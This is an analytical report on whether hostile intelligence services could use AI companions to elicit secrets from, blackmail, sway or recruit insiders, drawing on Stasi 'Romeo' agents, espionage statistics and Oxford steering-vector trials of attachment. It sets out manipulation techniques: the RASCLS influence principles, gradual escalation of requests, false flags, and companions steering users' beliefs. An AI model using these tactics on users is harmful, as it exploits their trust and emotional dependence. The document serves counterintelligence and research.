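# AI Companions as a Means of Manipulating and Recruiting Insiders

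## What AI companions are and what the concern about insiders is

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies sell some systems, such as Replika and Character.AI, for this purpose, but many people also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini this way. Users tell these systems about their marriages, health and bad days at work, and some of those users hold security clearances or the passwords to other people's computers. Since 2023, a small number of intelligence analysts and former intelligence officers have warned that a hostile government could exploit this intimacy to obtain an organisation's secrets, or even to turn an employee against it.

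### How a companion works

A modern AI companion is built on a large language model, a program that produces a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The model on its own has no settled character and keeps no record of past conversations, so ordinary software around it supplies both. Before each reply, that software combines instructions describing a persona (a name, an age, a way of talking) with the latest part of the conversation and notes from earlier conversations. The model then continues this text by writing the persona's next line.

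*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports a month-long trial of a companion named Lita and describes its components in unusual detail. The researchers used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without further training, so everything particular to Lita came from text. The persona was a child of upper-primary-school age who answered casually in a sentence or two. Short-term memory held the last 20 turns, and long-term memory held up to 100 facts about each user. Another store held observations about the user's habits under four headings. Each observation had a confidence score that started at 0.3 and was designed to rise when a later observation matched it. Lita also had a "self-narrative", a set of entries about itself. For every reply, the model received the eight top-ranked entries from the self-narrative and the two observations with the highest confidence scores under each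 heading.

The operator, the company or group that runs a companion, controls all of this. It can swap the model, rewrite the persona and edit the memories, and it can normally read the conversations, because the model has to receive them in readable form. (A hobbyist who runs a model on a home computer is their own operator, but few people do this.) The operator can make these changes without the user seeing them. Chip Usher, who spent 32 years in the CIA, describes an example in SpyCast's podcast interview *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment Tool* (2026). He says an update turned the music player in his ten-year-old son's bedroom into a conversational AI, and the manufacturer didn't tell customers. Usher's wife found out when she walked past the room and heard the boy talking with it about school. When she asked why, he called the device his most sympathetic friend.

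Commercial apps gather a good deal of information about users before the first real conversation. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined the five companion apps with the largest user bases that met their criteria. Replika opened with a long survey about the user's desires and mental health. In other apps, users could choose a character's appearance, age and background story, which reveals something about the user. App operators also report collecting or sharing users' interactions and training models on them, according to Brigham, in *Risks in the AI Companion App Ecosystem*. It is less clear how well operators protect the stored conversations. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, warned that such apps could expose highly sensitive data, but they studied only what an ordinary user can see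 and did not test server security.

Brigham and her co-authors found 489 companion apps in the Apple and Google stores. To count, an app had to offer a lasting character, allow free conversation and generate its replies with an AI model instead of a script. These criteria exclude ChatGPT, which has no lasting social character. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of apps, but it gives a misleading picture of where people seek company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a survey of 2,028 British adults in which a third (33%) said they had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support within the previous year, and 8% did so weekly. Most (68%) used general-purpose AI, while 5% used AI designed for companionship. In American surveys, which used a narrower question, 16% of adults had used AI for social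 companionship, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

*Digital Companionship* (2025) found that people on both ChatGPT and Replika moved freely between practical help and companionship. This matters to an employer with secrets because someone may talk about their divorce in the same window they use to debug a work script. *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), a policy brief from FDD, a Washington research institute, treats purpose-built companions as the security problem and sets aside ChatGPT and its rivals as tools for answering questions and completing tasks. Because users mix the two roles, a policy based on that distinction would miss most of the behaviour it is meant to address.

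### Insiders and the people who recruit them

An insider is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's secrets, systems or premises. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security, Martin and Mercer (2025) use the word only for people who betray the trust that came with their access. The broader sense is more useful here because the question is how a loyal employee might become disloyal, or do harm while staying loyal. Martin and Mercer also sort insiders along several scales, two of which matter a great deal for companions: how deliberately the person acts, and how far an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces them. They consider the most dangerous insiders to be those recruited and directed by a capable outside power.

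Intelligence services produce such people through a standard procedure that practitioners call the recruitment cycle. A case officer, who finds and runs human sources, carries it out. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, lists its five stages as spot, assess, develop, recruit and handle. The officer spots someone who appears to have useful access, assesses whether that person might cooperate and why, and develops the relationship, often over months, before making any improper request. Recruitment is the moment when the target agrees to work secretly for the other side. Handling is everything afterwards: tasks, payment, reassurance and keeping the source from getting caught.

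During much of this process, the officer practises elicitation, drawing out information in conversation without the speaker noticing the purpose. For example, a remark about long hours may prompt the speaker to describe the project that caused them.

Intelligence officers use the acronym MICE for the motives of the people they recruit. It stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Compromise means a hold over the person, such as evidence of a crime or an affair. Some writers replace it with "coercion." SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a think-tank report on using AI throughout the recruitment cycle, does the same. Ego covers vanity, resentment and the wish to matter to somebody. MICE has no separate category for affection, although spies have often relied on it.

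### Four different harms

Warnings about AI companions tend to treat four outcomes as one, though they require different things from the attacker and the victim. Ruth, a hypothetical systems administrator, manages servers for a naval radar manufacturer and talks to a companion most evenings.

**An unwitting leak.** Ruth complains to her AI companion that she lost her weekend to the remote-access server, that the supplier's security patch broke it, and that the old version will have to run until Thursday. Anyone who reads the conversation now knows about a weakness and how long it will last, though Ruth doesn't realize she has told an outsider anything. This was elicitation if someone had instructed the companion to bring up her work, but not if she was simply venting. The damage is the same either way, because the attacker only needs access to the text.

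**Blackmail.** Months after Ruth told her companion about an affair with a colleague, a stranger with a stolen copy of the conversation quotes a few lines to her and demands a password. Ruth knows she is being blackmailed. The companion hasn't persuaded her of anything and was only where the material was stored. There is some precedent in the reports of extortion that followed a data breach at the companion site Muah.AI.

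Over a winter, the companion repeatedly mentions civilians killed by the navy that buys her firm's radar. By spring, Ruth has come to believe that the firm's work is wrong. She might resign, argue with her manager, or carry on as before. To change her opinion this way, the attacker must be able to shape what the companion writes, so stolen transcripts are not enough.

In **knowing recruitment**, Ruth creates an account on the firm's network for someone who has no right to one, aware that she is breaking her employer's trust, and does it again when asked. She does not have to know who she is really serving. She may think she is helping a journalist, a peace group or even the companion itself.

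One outcome can lead to another. Blackmail is the C in MICE, and a changed opinion might supply the I. But each outcome needs its own evidence. We can learn little about whether Ruth would open that account from an experiment in which a chatbot shifts people's views on tax policy, and even less from a leaked database of intimate conversations.

### Where the worry came from

The earliest developed version of the concern appears to be *Chatbot Honeypot*, a July 2023 opinion essay by Remaya M. Campbell, an American intelligence analyst. Campbell (2023) began with Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman accused of leaking classified documents to an online group of friends, and pointed out that some of the friends in such conversations would soon be software. The version published in Scientific American was mostly about the first two harms. She described a new kind of insider threat, the "unwitting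 leaker" who goes to a chatbot for connection and reveals something sensitive in the process, and she noted that the nude pictures and sexual confessions users send could be used for blackmail. She also argued that people with clearances might be unusually drawn to companions because their employers discourage them from discussing work, or the strain of it, with anyone at home.

Campbell conceded that there was no sign that the most popular apps were exploitative. She worried that a malicious app could hide among the many imitations from little-known developers. She had created her own companion, Jed, without checking who owned the company. On the first morning, Jed asked what she did for a living. This is an ordinary question, but a case officer would ask it too, and the motive can't be judged from the wording.

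Former intelligence officers wrote about the subject in 2025 and 2026, but much of their work concerns slightly different uses of AI. Mulligan discusses AI as an aid to human officers, such as a model that reads a target's social media and suggests how to talk to them. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), where Usher now works, mainly imagines software behind a false human identity. Usher says in the interview that the SCSP report was not about AI companions as such. Someone targeted by software posing as a human believes that a stranger has approached them, whereas a companion's user knows that it is software, went looking for it, and may have been confiding in it for a year before anyone hostile took an interest.

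Usher goes further than Campbell on companions themselves, arguing that they already do much of a case officer's early work by learning what motivates a person and where that person is vulnerable. He fears that Chinese intelligence services may soon deploy companions that only look commercial. ChinaTalk's *The US-China AI Companion Race* goes further still, forecasting that by 2030 the most effective intelligence operations will run through companions, which could identify people with access to classified programmes, find the ones bitter about a missed promotion, and choose the words most likely to turn them. FDD's brief is closer to the third harm. It recommends that American security agencies assess whether foreign powers could use companion platforms for influence or ideological manipulation.

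### The argument in five premises

Put together, the full case for worrying about recruitment needs five claims.

1. Some insiders become attached to AI companions, in the sense that they seek contact and feel distress at separation.
2. Attached people disclose things to the companion that an adversary could use.
3. Attached people comply: they do what the companion suggests, even when it costs them something.
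4. A hostile party can read the conversations or control the companion.
5. These add up to recruitment that is worth the attacker's trouble.

Not every harm needs every premise. A leak requires only that the user disclose something and that someone read it, so it can happen to a person who has no particular attachment to the companion and just likes to talk. Blackmail is similar, but the victim must also give in to the threat. Knowing recruitment needs the third premise in a strong form, in which the user's compliance extends to crime and not merely to buying a subscription or trying a new diet. It also needs the fourth in a strong form, in which an outsider has continuing control of the companion, because a thief who only has old conversations can't use them to steer the user. A companion is *compromised* if outsiders control it or have taken its data, or if its underlying model pursues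 aims that its operator never intended.

The fifth premise can fail even if the other four are true. In an organisation of 5,000 people, the American figure of 16% would mean that roughly 800 have ever used AI for companionship. If one in twenty of those used the particular app that the attacker controls, an invented and probably generous share, that would leave 40 people. Many of them would not be emotionally attached to a companion, and most would have no access worth having. An attacker who wants one specific organisation may therefore find nobody useful. The odds are far better for an attacker who will accept any insider at any organisation in a country, or who controls a leading general-purpose chatbot, though such control is presumably much harder to get.

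### Has it happened?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an intelligence service recruiting someone through an AI companion. When SpyCast's host suggested to Usher that this might be happening now, Usher answered with what he worries about, and on North Korea he said he had no specific evidence. FDD's brief and ChinaTalk's essay also warn of the risk but cite no case.

This should count for something, but not a great deal. Successful recruitments are meant to stay secret, those that surface often do so years later, and companions of the present quality are only a few years old. Still, Western governments have readily publicised other online approaches. On June 3, 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint bulletin about China's use of professional networking sites, which AEI's *China's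 LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026) calls unprecedented. That same month the FBI disabled 13 websites that Chinese intelligence had allegedly used to blackmail Americans with security clearances into giving up sensitive information, according to The Star's *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials* (2026).

The closest documented misuse of artificial affection was aimed at getting money rather than secrets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. An automated chatbot handled part of the courtship, and people prompted ChatGPT by hand for the rest. The scammers wanted their victims to believe that a real partner was waiting.

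## How spies have used affection to recruit insiders

Long before software could help, intelligence services used honey traps, which are romantic or sexual relationships staged to obtain secrets, leverage or cooperation. East Germany used them most systematically. From the mid-1950s, the HVA, the foreign branch of the Stasi secret police, sent men to court women who worked in West German government offices. These "Romeo" agents are the best historical test of whether a relationship built on false pretences can turn a loyal employee, although the surviving evidence is less complete than their fame suggests.

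### The East German "Romeo" agents

Markus Wolf, who ran the HVA for nearly all of its existence, wanted to recruit clerical workers. According to the NZ Herald's account of archive research by the historian Gunnar Take, he reasoned that a senior official might see only his own part of the government, while secretaries, telephonists and filing clerks saw documents and heard gossip from all over it. Many of the women in these jobs were single or unhappily married, and the jobs paid badly. Bonn, the West German capital, had about 10,000 more women than men. Wolf thought the women wanted intimacy above all, so he often chose men for their warmth and emotional intelligence rather than their looks. *Romeo Spies*, a popular history from the CIA, reports that 99% of candidates failed the screening.

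Albert Weissbach, one of the Stasi's first Romeo spies in Bonn, posed as a salesman of hairdressing products and kitchenware. Erna Knaupmeier, a widowed mother who worked as a telephonist in the chancellor's office, bought something from him and asked him to stay and talk. Their relationship became intimate about a year later. Knaupmeier reported it to her superiors, but their background check found nothing because Weissbach was using his stepfather's surname. In 1962, after a tip-off, the Stasi called him home. He lured Knaupmeier and her son to Antwerp and begged her to come east with him, without telling her why. She refused, but then spent months paying the rent on his empty flat and posting him parcels. Although she was clearly attached to him, the Stasi got very little out of the relationship.

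On a weekend outing with Knaupmeier, Weissbach met Margarete Breitbach, secretary to Hans Kilb, the chancellor's personal assistant and fixer. Weissbach reported that she was intelligent, sociable and fond of clothes, and the Stasi noted that she liked the company of respectable, well-off older men. So it sent her Herbert Söhler, a divorced estate agent 23 years older than her. He was not especially handsome, but he had the money to move among Bonn's elite.

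In March 1956 Söhler followed her to a spa town and staged a chance meeting. She was there with a gentleman friend, and the next day she left for a sanatorium in the Bavarian Alps with a different one. Söhler tried again at her flat in Bonn, and for one of their first dates he took her flying over the city. The relationship became serious, but she sent him home by ten each night so her employers wouldn't suspect impropriety. Meanwhile he befriended her boss. He passed East Berlin details of Kilb's corrupt dealings and of an illegal spying operation against the chancellor's domestic opponents.

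He didn't ask Breitbach to spy until 1959, when he was ill and about to leave for the East. In a rented flat in the Swiss Alps, he told her that he had been loosely involved in a plot to kill Hitler, had later become an agent for the Red Army, and now had to go to the Soviet Union for treatment. He said that her employers would find out whom she had been sleeping with, that nobody would believe she hadn't known, and that her only option was to join him. She wept, but told him that she loved him. Three days later he asked her to put her feelings in a letter, because he needed it to convince Moscow that she wouldn't give him up. He said Moscow would also want diplomatic telegrams, classified reports and the names of the chancellor's visitors, and she agreed.

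Söhler even lied about his employer, which was really East Germany. Spies call this kind of pretence about whom the recruiter serves a false flag. He first offered protection, then asked for a love letter, and only later asked for a telegram. By the time the documents came up, he could present handing them over as part of what the couple had to do to stay together.

After about three years of courtship, Breitbach supplied minor material to a new Stasi contact for only a few months, then left her job and married a former boyfriend. She never saw Söhler again. The Stasi's best material from the affair came from before she knew the Stasi was involved.

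The Stasi nevertheless taught the case as a model. After a long run of failures, Wolf ordered a review of what had worked, and two officers wrote it up in a 1974 doctoral thesis, which Take found in the Stasi archive in 2018. Psychologists studied the Romeos' tone of voice and the wording of their love letters. Some Romeos visited only every few weeks, pretending to travel on business, to keep the women longing for them. It was not unusual for a Romeo to wait years before asking for anything secret. Others moved quickly. The CIA account describes a translator at the American embassy who got engaged three months after meeting her Romeo in 1977 and gave him thousands of documents over their 12-year relationship.

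The cover story usually gave the woman a respectable reason to help. The translator's Romeo posed as a scientist at a company devoted to world peace. Another told an interpreter at NATO that he worked for Danish military intelligence, so she could believe her documents were going to an ally. She was a devout Catholic, and when guilt troubled her, the Stasi sent a Danish-speaking agent dressed as a priest, who heard her confession and encouraged her to continue. Romeos almost always made the request in a neutral country, in case they needed to escape. According to the CIA account, many women ended the relationship when they were asked. It gives no number, so the success rate is unknown.

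The consequences of discovery varied widely. Neither Knaupmeier nor Breitbach seems to have faced any legal penalty. A secretary known as Inge, whose wedding the Stasi had staged, learned that it was a hoax only when police arrested her in 1977, and a court sentenced her to four years and three months. The embassy translator went on trial in 1996, five years after a Stasi defector had betrayed her, and received a suspended sentence. She spent the trial trying to find out whether her Romeo, by then dead, had really loved her. Another secretary in Bonn's Foreign Office confided in a friendly journalist who was actually a West German agent. He talked her into confessing, but she warned her lover first, which gave him time to flee. The government tried to prevent more cases through publicity, including a film in which one of the women told her story to other secretaries, as the Los Angeles Times'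 *Anonymous Secretary Stars as Spy* reported.

Popular accounts of these affairs disagree on basic points. Gabriele Gast, an analyst in West Germany's foreign intelligence service, is probably the most famous of the women. While researching her doctorate in East Germany, she met a Romeo posing as a mechanic, and in the following years she smuggled out microfilm in fake deodorant bottles. According to the CIA account, which doesn't name her but is evidently about her, she had fallen in love with the excitement of espionage, not with the man. According to NDTV, she spied for love, believing the documents would secure the couple's future. The two accounts can't both be right about her main motive, which we would need to know to judge whether affection recruits people.

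The numbers are just as uncertain. The NZ Herald reports that Wolf's men had placed at least 40 such women in the West German government by the end of the 1980s, while the CIA account says that West Germany prosecuted 40 women for espionage. A single figure seems to have changed meaning as it was repeated. Much of the evidence that could settle the matter is gone, because the HVA destroyed almost its entire archive in the first half of 1990 (Herbstritt, 2017, *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik*). Herbstritt estimates that about 12,000 West Germans worked secretly for the Stasi over 40 years, a quarter of them women. Forty is a tiny share of that, even if several of the forty worked very close to the chancellor.

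### Blackmail and devotion

Many of the women the Romeos recruited spied for the sake of the relationship, so the agent had to keep the relationship going. In spy films, the affair is often only a way to get compromising photographs, and the victim cooperates out of fear after being threatened with them. Professionals strongly prefer recruiting through affection to recruiting through blackmail.

Wolf thought blackmail was futile. A 1959 draft Stasi guideline, described by Herbstritt, warned that a blackmailed agent has no reason to be loyal or honest and is especially open to offers from the other side. CIA training discourages coercion for similar reasons. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, says that coerced agents tend to be angry and to do only enough to avoid punishment.

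Court records support the professionals' view of blackmail. Herbstritt analysed the cases of roughly 500 West Germans whom prosecutors charged in the 1990s with working for the Stasi. Many told the court that they had acted under pressure, but Herbstritt found only four whom the Stasi had actually blackmailed, and even they could have broken off contact once they were home. Among informants who lived inside East Germany, between a quarter and a half had experienced pressure or coercion. Blackmail worked much better where the Stasi could reach the person. An attacker who meets the target only through an app has the same disadvantage that the Stasi had in West Germany. Still, an attacker at any distance can wreck a marriage by exposing a stolen conversation, and the websites that the FBI disabled in June 2026 suggest that some intelligence services think threats are worth trying.

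In the same 500 cases, motives shifted after recruitment, so officers had to keep working to retain the agents, whether they had first agreed out of love or belief. Most began out of some kind of political conviction, and only about 15% purely for money. The conviction usually faded as they lived with secrecy and the fear of arrest. Their officers had prepared for this by urging them to accept payment and sign receipts, which made it harder to quit. In the end, 80% to 90% received pay beyond their expenses. Klaus Rösler, an HVA colonel who wrote a dissertation on the subject in 1972, observed that new agents often soon doubted their decision and that an officer might have to recruit them again.

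### What RASCLS says about building a bond

Burkett's article mainly argues against MICE, the list of motives that intelligence officers traditionally use. He thinks MICE teaches officers to look for weaknesses and use them to control people, which makes officers misread their own agents. His chief example is Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985, intending to sell a little information once, for $50,000. The KGB's Victor Cherkashin paid him, assured him that his safety was the KGB's only concern, and asked how it could protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames had come for money, but he responded to this offer of protection by writing down virtually every agent the CIA had in the Soviet Union.

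In place of MICE, Burkett proposes six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, under the acronym RASCLS.

| Principle | The idea | How a case officer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel obliged to return favours | Help with a visa or a small problem, then ask for a favour back |
| Authority | People tend to comply with those who seem powerful or expert | Dress the part, and hint at the backing of a government |
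| Scarcity | People value what they may soon lose | Warn that superiors will end the relationship without proof of its usefulness |
| Commitment and consistency | People try to act in line with what they have already said and done | Ask for an internal phone directory first and for secrets later |
| Liking | People like those who resemble and praise them | Find shared interests, flatter, and move from friend to confidant |
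| Social proof | People look to others to see what is normal | Mention other partners who brought out documents in the same way |

Liking matters throughout recruitment. In Burkett's account, the officer wants the target to feel that the officer may be the only person who truly understands him, and so look forward to each meeting. Through the friendship, the officer also learns where the target feels undervalued. Burkett argues that Pyotr Popov, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA in the 1950s and is usually remembered as needing money, was also influenced by his case officer's strong resemblance to Popov's older brother.

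Recruiters can ask for more over time because each favour commits the insider further. Someone who has handed over a phone directory has started to see himself as a person who shares things, and refusing the next request would mean admitting that the first favour was a mistake. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC), describes a friendship that developed this way. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for China, met the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen at a party in 2006. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas, including the gambling, and raised the prospect of a partnership in a consulting firm. He asked first for publicly available reports, then for restricted papers, and finally for classified ones. Bergersen believed the documents were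 going to Taiwan. He was sentenced to 57 months in prison.

Söhler had used several of these principles half a century earlier. He was about to leave, and he got the letter first. But six principles this broad will fit almost any successful recruitment in hindsight, so the match deserves a little suspicion. Cialdini's experiments concerned everyday requests, such as whether people agree to a small favour after being asked for a bigger one. Burkett extends the principles to treason by analogy and through famous cases. RASCLS is useful for describing what good case officers do and gives some idea of what to look for in a transcript, but it can't be used to estimate how many people would give in.

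### Courtship by message

The Romeos had to meet their targets in person, which cost money and risked arrest. David Slater's case suggests that meeting in person may be unnecessary. Slater, a retired army lieutenant colonel, worked as a civilian for the US Air Force at Strategic Command in Nebraska. In early 2022 he attended top secret briefings on Russia's war against Ukraine. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he was exchanging emails and messages over the same weeks with someone on a foreign dating site who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine.

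Her questions were affectionate and direct. On March 11 she asked what was on the screens in "the special room". Four days later she praised Slater for telling her about a train journey by NATO members before it was on the news, and called him "my secret informant love". She asked whether NATO and President Biden had a secret plan to help. In late April she mentioned that he had a shift in the operations center that day and must be hearing interesting things. He sent her classified information about military targets on March 28 and about Russian military capabilities on April 13.

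He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in July 2025. The information was classified secret, and he had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation, according to the US Department of Justice's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Disclose Unlawfully Classified National*. A judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and fined him $25,000. The Associated Press' *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years for sharing classified* (2025) notes that court documents never identified his contact or the country, if any, she worked for. She may have been an intelligence officer, a fraudster or a Ukrainian acting out of curiosity.

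Slater was experienced and disclosed the secrets knowingly, having completed training on unauthorised disclosure and counterintelligence only seven months before the first charged leak. The indictment dates the correspondence from February 2022, so he was sending secrets within about two months, while some Romeos waited years to ask. The case shows that a relationship conducted only by text can be strong enough to lead at least one person to leak secrets. It is weaker evidence about AI companions, because Slater's contact claimed to be a human being in a country under invasion and telling her things could feel like helping her, whereas a companion's user knows there is no such person to help.

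Spies have also used invented women to get malicious software onto targets' devices. Israel's military has repeatedly accused Hamas of running fake profiles of young women who persuaded soldiers to install spyware disguised as ordinary apps. In 2021 the security company Proofpoint described "Marcella Flores", a persona it linked to Iran, who befriended an employee of an aerospace contractor's subsidiary over many months and then sent a malicious file. In both cases the target had to trust the woman enough to open or install something, but did not have to change loyalties. The allegations against Pradeep Kurulkar, who ran an Indian defence laboratory, are closer to Slater's case. Police arrested him in 2023 and accused him of discussing missile projects with a supposed girlfriend whom they traced to Pakistan.

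### How often affection produces a spy

Famous seductions are a poor guide to how people usually come to spy. Herbig's study is a better one because it covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. Of the 207 she classifies by how they started, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 people, just over a quarter of the 207, while friends recruited 22 and relatives 8. Volunteers most commonly began by contacting an embassy.

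Herbig also assigned each person one main motive:

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Thrills and the wish for recognition account for the few who remain. Ingratiation, the desire to win someone's favour, is the nearest category to affection. It was the main motive for 19 of the 209, or 9%. It has become much more common as a contributing motive, and played some part for 22 of the 67 people who began spying after 1990, up from 6 of the 68 who began before 1980. But the category is broad, so seduction by a spy must account for only part of it. It includes Donald Keyser, who was helping his lover, a foreign intelligence officer, with her graduate research, and Nathaniel Nicholson,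 who was helping his imprisoned father.

These figures leave out everyone who was never caught, and a skilfully handled recruit may be less likely to be caught than an amateur who telephones an embassy. Herbig's team inferred motives from public sources, often relying on what offenders said afterwards, and she acknowledges that ranking those motives was subjective. Even so, an attacker who relied on affection alone would be betting on a motive that has rarely been enough by itself, since only 8 of the 209 spied purely to please someone.

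Affection probably matters more once the spying has begun. Spies can share their secret with almost nobody except their handler, and Herbig describes how they can come to depend on the handler for reassurance. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, volunteered to spy for Moscow and communicated through letters left at hiding places. In March 2000, after a long gap, he left a letter complaining that he had nearly sacrificed himself to help and had received silence in return, and asking his handlers at least to say goodbye.

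## How strongly people become attached to AI companions

Robert Hanssen complained when his handlers went silent. He sought contact and suffered without it, which is what psychologists look for when they measure attachment. The argument about companions begins with the claim that some insiders come to feel this way about software. Testing that claim requires distinguishing use, attachment and dependence. Use is time spent with the system, which researchers measure from surveys or server records. They usually measure attachment by asking people how sad they feel when the conversations end. Dependence means that someone keeps going back after the benefit has faded. It is harder to establish because heavy use alone doesn't prove it, since a person could talk with a chatbot every evening for a year and not mind when the app shut down.

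### How many people use AI for company

A third of British adults had turned to AI for company or support, and 4% did so every day, according to a survey reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

According to a chart caption in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the product figures, including the 5% for dedicated companion apps, are shares of the people who reported any companionship use, not of all adults. Since a third of adults reported such use, less than 2% of all adults had used a dedicated companion app for company, or about 33 people in the sample. By the same arithmetic, around 22% of adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for company.

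The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 British adults in December 2025. Among regular users of language models, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, and a quarter at least occasionally wanted meaningful conversation. These are shares of regular users, and Kirk's survey used a different denominator, so we can't compare the two to see whether the habit has spread.

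### The Oxford and AI Security Institute trials

Surveys also can't show whether a chatbot's behaviour causes attachment, since affectionate or lonely people may choose the warmer product. Kirk and her co-authors avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to warmer or colder versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B.

The researchers changed the model's warmth by altering its activations, the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. They first collected thousands of pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair responding to the same message. One reply invited a relationship through humour, claimed feelings and signs of investment in the user, while the other was distant. They used these pairs to train a "steering vector", a list of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when added to the activations and cold replies more likely when subtracted. If *h*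 is the activations at one middle layer of the model and *v* is the vector, the steered model continues from *h* + λ*v*. The trials used five values of λ, from −1 (most formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (most relationship-seeking).

The researchers steered the model, although a written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, because users can get a model to depart from its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

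In the main trial, 2,028 adults, chosen to match the British population in age, gender and race, signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional matters or British policy, and to use a model either with or without summaries of their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later, bringing the total to 3,534 participants.

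The researchers borrowed a distinction from the study of addiction between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two normally go together, but a gambler can keep wanting to play long after the fun has gone. The researchers measured liking by having participants rate how likeable and engaging the model was after every conversation. They measured wanting mainly through a weekly question about separation distress, in which participants rated how far they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

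In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because participants were tiring of the relationship-seeking versions and slowly coming to like the distant ones. Their desire to keep talking to the AI did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, separation distress was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group as the weeks passed, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The sense of being understood declined, and it declined faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

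The topic of conversation mattered, as did the warmth of the model's replies. The table gives the average differences in points on scales of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
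| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Reliance here means wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, using information from it, or acting on its advice. Talking about personal matters raised reliance about three times as much as warmth did, and the gap widened over the month. This is a problem for any policy aimed only at flirtatious apps, because people can also come to rely on a fairly dry assistant for help with their problems.

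People clearly noticed when the model had access to earlier conversations, but surprisingly, most measures of attachment did not change. People even felt remembered by the warm versions that had no memory.

Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking setting of +0.5 and fell at +1, where the model's displays of emotion seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of about +0.28, more than halfway to the peak. A hostile operator who simply turned up the affection could therefore end up with a less appealing companion than the ordinary product.

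The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones did, a slight benefit that shrank over the month. At the end, the warm and cold groups had similar scores on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had argued about policy, a difference of 0.06 of a standard deviation.

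### How much six points means

Six points out of 100 is a modest difference, and it compares two kinds of chatbot rather than having a chatbot with having none. Average scores for separation distress, reliance and feeling understood were all between about 42 and 50, where 50 is halfway between strong disagreement and strong agreement. On average, participants did not quite agree that they were sad when the week's conversations ended.

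An average of six points could mean that everyone felt a little sadder, or that one person in ten felt 60 points sadder and the rest felt no different. A recruiter needs only a few strongly attached people, so the spread matters more than the average.

To find such people, Kirk and her co-authors tracked how much each participant liked and wanted the model over the month. Both measures rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm version of the model instead of policy debates with a cold one.

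The 23% deserves some scepticism because it depends on the direction of each person's trend, not its size. Someone whose sadness rose by two points while their enthusiasm fell by one would count. Separation distress was also rising in every group towards the end of the study. The people counted showed a pattern that resembles early dependence, but few of them can have been so dependent that they were unable to stop.

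Participants' behaviour gives some support to the questionnaire results. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. Their separation distress averaged 66, against 36 for those who left immediately. People who had talked with the model for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked with it only once. Some of this may be politeness, and across the whole range from cold to warm, the warmer versions did not draw significantly more goodbyes.

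The trial probably understates the effects of AI companions on committed users. Its participants were paid to talk for a few minutes a day with a partner they had not chosen, whereas a committed user might design a companion, name it and spend hours with it. That kind of use is hard to test in a trial because ethics boards would be reluctant to let researchers randomly assign people to a year of it.

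### Attachment among ChatGPT users

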